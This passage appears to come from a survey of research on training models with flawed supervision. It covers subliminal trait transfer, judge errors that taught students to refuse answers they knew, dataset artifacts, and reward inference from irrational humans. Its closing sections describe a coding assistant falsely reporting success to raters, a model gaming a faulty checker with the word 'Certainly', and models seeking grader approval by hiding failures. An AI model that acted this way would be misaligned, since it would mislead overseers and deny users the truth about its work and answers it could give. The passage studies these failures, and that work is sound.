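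Other conditions make the effect look fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the full model. It was strongest with a moderate number of added weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues saw more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

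The sycophancy result doesn't fit the first condition, since the teachers were Qwen models and the student was an OLMo model. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they do in real preference data. They also selected ordinary preference pairs that a model told to be sycophantic would favor, and these pairs had the same effect on students from other model families.

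Hu and colleagues look for hidden traits in a dataset before training on it by searching for the system prompt that would make the data most likely. On lists of numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, their method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded even with data that had no visible effect on the student, so a student can fail to pick up a trait that is present in its training data.

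A teacher can pass on a trait just by choosing between examples that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge with a favorite animal chose between them. Training the student on those choices with DPO moved it toward the judge's animal, and training it on the reversed choices moved it away. The judge picked the lists that its instruction made more likely, a finer measure than the written verdicts most judges give.

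Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with GRPO, where the student received only scores for its own answers. They detected a transfer in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, task and animals. The effects were tiny, typically changing the student's odds of naming one animal over another by about 7%, and in most cases its actual choices hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

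A student may pick up a general tendency to mention owls rather than a liking for them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments can't distinguish the two, because the teacher always likes the animal. Kim and Choi told some judges that they hated the animal, and the judges' bias toward larger or smaller numbers stayed largely the same. Students can pick up other things along with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the student's wording also moved closer to the teacher's, even after the researchers removed the animals' names.

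### What a judge's verdicts teach

Many developers use a language model as the judge where no answer key exists, hoping the student model will benefit from the judge's knowledge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in 814 training runs. Students with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or responded "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for not answering.

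One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was too lenient at its normal setting, so the researchers made it stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. It then rejected many right answers, especially about countries that no longer exist. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve questions about the capitals of former states in its 750-question training set, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former states whose capitals it had known, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

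Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give, getting 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The researchers also set the twelve verdicts by hand, kept everything else the same, and found that the verdicts caused the refusals. Llama refused 31% of the other capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, it refused 5% when none were rejected and 90% when all were. Overall accuracy and refusal rate looked much the same as after equally strict random rejections, so the usual checks would miss the loss.

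A judge's knowledge helped students very little on new questions. Students trained with the answer key, or with a judge that knew the answers, corrected about one more answer in a hundred than students trained without that knowledge. They were also no better at choosing when to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and stayed silent if they disagreed. A reward can only select among answers the student already produces, and a verdict on one country's capital contains no information about another's.

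The contrast fits the statistical account of random and systematic errors. When a grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, students learned those answers for the training questions, but on new questions the grader would have accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance. When the grader's mistakes instead involved a recognizable kind of question, students extended them to the whole kind. The experiments cover only short factual answers, and one attempt to find the same effect in a task about refusing requests was inconclusive.

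### Habits from separate datasets

Similar side effects appear even when training doesn't compare answers. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, and a model may learn to recognize the dataset instead of the situation that calls for the behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for prompts that trigger a behavior in the wrong situation. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle.

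These were leading models in late 2025. The tool looks for failures, so its results don't show how often failures occur in normal use, but many of them still occurred when the prompt was reworded.

For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers could trace failures to their likely sources:

- The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one programming dataset. Tülu sometimes answers formally worded questions about other subjects with code.
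- Only 220 of some 940,000 prompts teach Tülu that the Allen Institute for AI made it. Tülu sometimes names the institute as the maker of other companies' models too.
- About 250 examples correct false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. Tülu learned to deny true ones as well, including Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod.

The researchers tested the last explanation by retraining the model. Removing the false claims or adding questions about true inventions made it deny fewer true facts, and it still rejected over 90% of false ones. A model can't learn when to agree from a dataset in which the user is always wrong.

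### How far mixed sources help

Developers can vary their sources and have a judge compare the answers in each pair, instead of always preferring the same model. In the sycophancy experiments, the judged pairs raised OLMo's rate by 8.6 points, while the fixed pair raised it by 25.6. Tülu 3's original DPO data consists entirely of judged pairs, and training on it lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank, Ying and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

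These comparisons change both the number of generators and the ranking method, so they can't show which matters more. The nine-generator experiment changed only the sources and kept a rough ranking by test scores. It recovered much less of the benchmark gap, which suggests that diversity alone isn't enough.

Some bias will remain even with many generators and a fair judge. For a pool of models, a shortcut's accuracy is one half plus half the size of the average gap, with gaps in opposite directions canceling. That average is zero only if the feature is unrelated to quality. If the models that write the best answers also tend to be the most sycophantic, a judge that picks the best answers will still favor sycophantic models.

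Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. When Yue and Vance replaced the single strict judge with a majority vote of five, their two students still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such refusals.

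Training without a judge also worked well. The researchers sampled 32 answers from the untrained student for each question and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Students trained this way refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals, and on average they scored within 0.2 points of students trained with the answer key. The method did worse for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of trivia questions, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Setting the threshold properly therefore takes some correct labels.

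## Learning values from flawed human feedback

An answer key can reveal a person's errors on factual questions, but there is no answer key for what people value. A learner has only what people choose, do and rate, and people choose badly when they are tired, short-sighted or misinformed. The learner needs a *model of the human*, an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices and mistakes, to separate what people want from the errors they make. This applies the fifth view, inference about an example's source, to people.

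### What a mistake reveals

The most common model of the human is *Boltzmann rationality*. It assumes that a person picks option $a$, which has reward $r(a)$, with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta r(a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

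Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. According to the model, the odds equal $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is how much more reward tea gives than coffee. So $d = \ln(7.3)/\beta$, or about $2/\beta$.

| Assumed $\beta$ | What the 88/12 split implies |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tea is better by 1 |
| 1 | Tea is better by 2 |
| 0.5 | Tea is better by 4 |
| −1 | Coffee is better by 2 |

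The learner can infer only the product $\beta d$ from the choices, so it can't distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference. A perfect chooser (infinite $\beta$) always takes the better drink, which reveals which drink is better but not by how much. Someone with $\beta = 0$ picks at random, so their choices reveal nothing. Someone with a negative $\beta$ tends to pick the worse option, so the learner should draw the opposite conclusion from their choices. Few people are like that, but the same pattern appears in a dataset if someone accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

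Occasional mistakes are therefore useful to a learner, because people in this model make large mistakes less often than small ones. If tea is better by 1, 2, 3 or 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time. With enough choices, a learner can tell these four cases apart, which it couldn't do if the person chose perfectly and picked tea every time.

### When irrational behavior is more informative

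In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether this holds for other kinds of irrationality. They simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward. A rational planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the best reward it can expect afterwards. The researchers changed one part of that calculation at a time. Some simulated people cared only about the near future, some expected good luck, and others misjudged how much control they had over events.

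The first tests used twenty small random worlds with 64 possible rewards each. The learner knew which bias the person had and how strong it was, and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. After the learner observed 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than rational behavior did. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

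A driving simulation shows why short-sighted planning can help a learner infer what a driver values. A car has to merge into traffic, and the learner must work out which of four rewards the driver has. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Identifying one reward among four takes 1.39 nats (natural-log units) of information. The driver's behavior supplied 0.004 nats when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.56 with five steps, and 0.70 with three, about half of the total.

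The advantage depends on the learner knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs than it had before seeing any behavior. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

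A learner that was given the kind of bias but not its strength often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modeled one form of short-sightedness as another. But each simulated person had a single bias that fitted a formula, while real people have several at once, including some nobody has described.

### Why behavior and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner can't infer both a person's reward and their biases from behavior without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

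Consider a chess player who loses most games. Several pairs predict exactly the same moves:

| What the player wants | How the player turns this into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Aims to win but overlooks threats |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Always does what is most wanted |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Always does what is least wanted |
| To lose | Plans as the first player would for the opposite goal |

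The second row shows that behavior alone can't rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores its goal could behave the same way under all of them. Watching the player in more games doesn't help. Citing earlier work on corrupted rewards, the researchers add that a learner can't avoid the risk by being cautious either, because whatever policy it follows, some possible reward makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

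Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity $K$ of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Their argument has three steps.

First, any pair that fits the behavior contains the policy, since a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") recovers it. A few more short instructions turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs in the middle three rows. If these instructions add at most $c$ to the program, then

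$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations.

Second, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. Simplicity therefore can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

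The third step is argued informally rather than proved. An acceptable description of the person is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include many details about when and how badly the person errs. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and between people, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions.

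The result is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol. The researchers answer that any reasonable language can express their instructions briefly, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

A stronger objection is that people infer goals from flawed behavior all the time. We can usually tell that a beginner at chess wants to win, and we mostly agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which they call *normative assumptions*. Another proposal treats biases as the result of making the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

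A learner that asks people what they want still has to assume that they usually mean what they say, because an answer is also behavior. A language model may get some of these assumptions from its pretraining, since novels, biographies and advice columns are full of judgments about what people wanted and where they went wrong. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the assumptions would come from human judgments rather than from simplicity. The model would also learn any errors in those judgments.

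### How an error in the model carries over

Every model of the human will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as you like in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers.

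The construction assumes a person who strongly favors exactly the observed actions, but only if they have a particular goal. For example, a driver might be far more likely to turn the wheel by exactly 12.0371 degrees if they are heading for the airport. This hardly changes the driver's overall behavior, because the range of angles is so narrow. But if the one turn in the data is 12.0371 degrees, it is strong evidence about the destination, and a learner using the ordinary model of drivers misses it.

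Nobody drives like that, and Hong and colleagues also give a condition that rules such cases out. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when behavior responds more sharply to the reward. If $c$ is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

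The condition is roughly that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. The researchers found a simple navigation task that breaks this natural-sounding condition. They also assume that perfect knowledge of the person's planning would identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity in the chess example.

In their experiments, smaller errors in the model did go with smaller errors in the reward. One test used recordings of ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed good piloting could mistake where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behavior into the learner's model, its estimate of the landing site improved steadily. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly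 easy because the landing site was the only unknown and each step moved the model directly toward the truth.

Chan and colleagues got poor results from assuming Boltzmann rationality, which is compatible with this bound. Treating a short-sighted person as a far-sighted one who makes some random mistakes is a large error, so the bound allows a large error in the inferred reward.

### Mistaking regret for reward

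Much of today's preference training may contain an error of this kind. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people prefer the stretch of behavior that earned more reward. Contrastive preference learning instead assumes that people prefer the one with less regret, or shortfall from the best available actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people choose based on regret but the learner treats their choices as based on reward.

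In their example, every step has a reward of −1, so two short stretches of a journey both earn −2, but one follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other heads the wrong way and has a regret of 4. Most people would prefer the first, although the rewards are equal. A learner trained on such choices recovers the advantage $A^*(s,a)$ of each action rather than the reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for the rest.

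Using this as a reward is harmless if the learner gets it exactly right. The highest total reward from any state is then 0, and earning it requires taking the best action at every step, so the best policies are the same as before. Training can even be faster, because the reward at each step immediately shows whether the action was right.

Estimation errors cause the trouble. Adding the same number to the value of every action doesn't change which of two equally long stretches scores higher, so the preferences can't determine that number. Suppose a delivery robot is 20 steps from its destination, and waiting for one step has a true advantage of −0.05. If every value comes out 0.1 too high, waiting scores +0.05 per step, and the robot can score more by waiting forever than by finishing the trip. If every value comes out 0.1 too low, finishing the trip scores −2, so crashing at once, which has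 a true advantage of −1, looks better at −1.1.

Knox and colleagues found this pattern in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences that followed the regret model. In 75 runs, treating the learned values as rewards gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest value. They could predict which approach would do better in 73 of those runs by checking whether the agent could gain or only lose by going in circles. Including zero-reward steps after the end of a task, when nothing happens, moved the values toward their proper level but didn't fully correct them.

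Confusing reward with advantage makes no practical difference in common preference training for chatbots. Developers treat each reply as a complete task, so the model picks the reply with the highest score whichever name they give the score. The confusion would matter more if they added up scores over a long conversation or task, because a model could then gain by prolonging it or stopping early.

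### Remedies and what they assume

The remedies that researchers have proposed each supply an assumption about how people err.

**Estimating each person's skill.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) assumes that person $i$ acts on a distorted version of the shared reward $\theta$, written $\theta + \epsilon_i$. The person follows this reward with precision $\beta_i$, which works like $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. The learner estimates $\theta$ and every person's $\epsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$ together, and gives less weight to people with low precision. In this setting, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can do no better than the average demonstrator.

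In a simulated landing task with imprecise and biased demonstrators, the method scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.81 for a method that treated them all alike. The two methods scored about the same with clean demonstrations. But the data can't show whether a habit shared by all the demonstrators is part of the goal or a distortion, just as labels can't reveal an error common to every supervisor. The researchers penalize large distortions, which makes the learner treat shared habits as part of the goal. They don't guarantee that the method will find the true reward.

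*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) assumes that a person demonstrating a task has one consistent policy in mind but makes mistakes in carrying it out. To infer what the person meant to do, the method lets the learner replace each demonstrated action with any other within a chosen distance, and looks for a simple policy that fits the altered data. For example, a robot can learn to hit the puck every time in air hockey even if its teacher sometimes narrowly misses. The method learned more effective policies than existing methods did, both in simulations and from real people, including in an air hockey experiment.

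A larger distance gives simpler policies that may differ more from what the person demonstrated, so the designers have to judge how clumsy their teachers are. The method also works best when errors are scattered. If a teacher always strikes the puck two centimeters too far left, that is already a simple and consistent policy, and the data contain no evidence of the error.

*Allowing for a limited shortfall.* Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't model mistakes at all. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behavior. The learner keeps every reward $r$ that is compatible with all the limits:

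$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. The researchers prove that it can shrink to the right rewards even if nobody comes close to the best behavior, as long as the demonstrators' strengths cover enough of the task between them.

They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under that reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method based on a Boltzmann-style model hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever most demonstrators did.

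The results were similar for a small language model that learned to judge chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made a dummy call for the others. The model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator, rising to 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They rule out the opposite of a person's values, because someone who is nearly the best at a task is nearly the worst at its opposite. A reward that is the same for everything still satisfies the limits, since everyone does equally well under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume is much worse, such as random behavior. A declared limit that is too strict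 can exclude the true reward, and nobody may know the right limit.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a preference model, rather than changing the model to fit people. Participants compared routes in a delivery game with known points for moves, coins and arrival. Some saw each route's total reward or its regret, some learned to calculate one of the two, and others answered a reworded question.

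Showing people the numbers and teaching them to use the numbers each brought their answers closer to the intended model. Rewording the question had clear effects only in some cases. Closer answers didn't guarantee a better result. Rewards learned from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from untrained people, but training people to use total reward gave comparatively poor results. When participants trained in one game and then played another, the effect lasted for total reward but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in a new game was too tiring.

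The experimenters assigned the participants their values, so any change in their answers had to be a change in how they expressed those values. Real raters have their own values, so training might also change which values they express, and developers would have difficulty telling the two changes apart.

### Disagreement and wrong labels

The people who rate answers for language models usually judge whole responses and have no points to add up. Their ratings also depend on more than a fixed preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they favored. They also cite work showing that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often reach different judgments.

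Developers can easily measure how often raters agree, but agreement is a poor guide to how often they are right. The online workers who ranked Atari runs for T-REX, for example, got between 12% and 37% of pairs wrong. If two raters each make a mistake with probability $e$, independently of each other, they agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

This gives 79% agreement for the lower error rate and 53% for the higher one. Even at 53%, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, each rater is right 63% of the time, and the majority of a large group would almost always be right. But raters who all favor longer answers can agree nearly every time while making the same mistakes.

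Some disagreement reflects sincere differences in preference rather than error. If 60% of people want a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a Boltzmann learner that pools their choices infers one typical person who slightly prefers bluntness. With $\beta = 1$, the inferred difference in reward is about 0.4, even if everyone on both sides feels strongly. Hong and colleagues point out that learning a reward from behavior doesn't settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

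Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels preserves the order of two answers on average (see the first view), but it distorts the size of the difference between them. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry learner infers if 10% of the labels are flipped and it doesn't allow for this.

| Raters who really prefer the better answer | True difference in score | Share recorded after flips | Inferred difference |
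|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 80.4% | 1.41 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 88.4% | 2.03 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 89.9% | 2.19 |

No inferred difference can exceed $\ln 9$, about 2.2, however bad the worse answer is. The noise compresses large differences much more than small ones, so dangerous advice can score only slightly below a dull answer. This compression matters little if the model only ranks answers to one question. But a policy that trades off a small, frequent gain against a rare disaster may accept too much risk, because the learned reward understates how bad the disaster is. If the flip rate is known, the learner can include it in its model of the human and undo the compression, but measuring the largest differences then takes many more labels.

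### Raters who can't see everything

Raters often see only part of what a model did. Suppose a coding assistant fails to fix a program and can either admit this or report success. The rater reads the final message but not the test results. The rater values working code at 10, an admitted failure at 4, and a hidden failure at 0. If the rater thinks reports of success are true 80% of the time, a false one looks worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rater prefers it to the honest message with probability $\sigma(0.5 \times (8-4))$, or 88%.

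A learner that assumes the rater saw everything will reason as in the tea example and conclude that hiding a failure is $2/0.5 = 4$ better than admitting it, when it is actually 4 worse. The rater's values and reasoning were sound, but the learner was wrong about what the rater knew. Adding raters who read the same messages makes the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion. The judge that rejected correct answers about former capitals did similar damage, because its errors were also concentrated in one recognizable kind of case.

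If the learner knew what the rater could see and what the rater believed, it could correctly conclude from the same choices that the rater values working code and prefers an honest failure to a hidden one. Raters' beliefs are hard to model because raters differ in how trusting they are and become more suspicious after being fooled. Showing raters the test results is more reliable when possible, but long tasks can produce more records than anyone has time to read.

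Training on such ratings can also change how a model presents honest work. If visible signs of success earn higher ratings, the model may add lengthy proof that the work succeeded, whether or not the user wants it.

### Learning to please the grader

The mistakes described so far are in the reward the learner infers. In reinforcement learning, the model could instead learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. In ordinary training, this is hard to distinguish from learning the intended behavior, because the grader usually approves of what the developers want.

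The two differ when the grader makes mistakes, but even then the evidence can be unclear. One of the arithmetic models described earlier learned to begin its answers with "Certainly" because a faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word. The model may have been aiming for approval, or training may have strengthened a habit that happened to earn rewards.

A better understanding of people may help less if the model aims for approval. A model that can predict when a rater will overlook a failure could discount the rater's mistaken approval, as the remedies above intend. But if training has taught it to seek approval, it could use the same prediction to decide which failures to hide.
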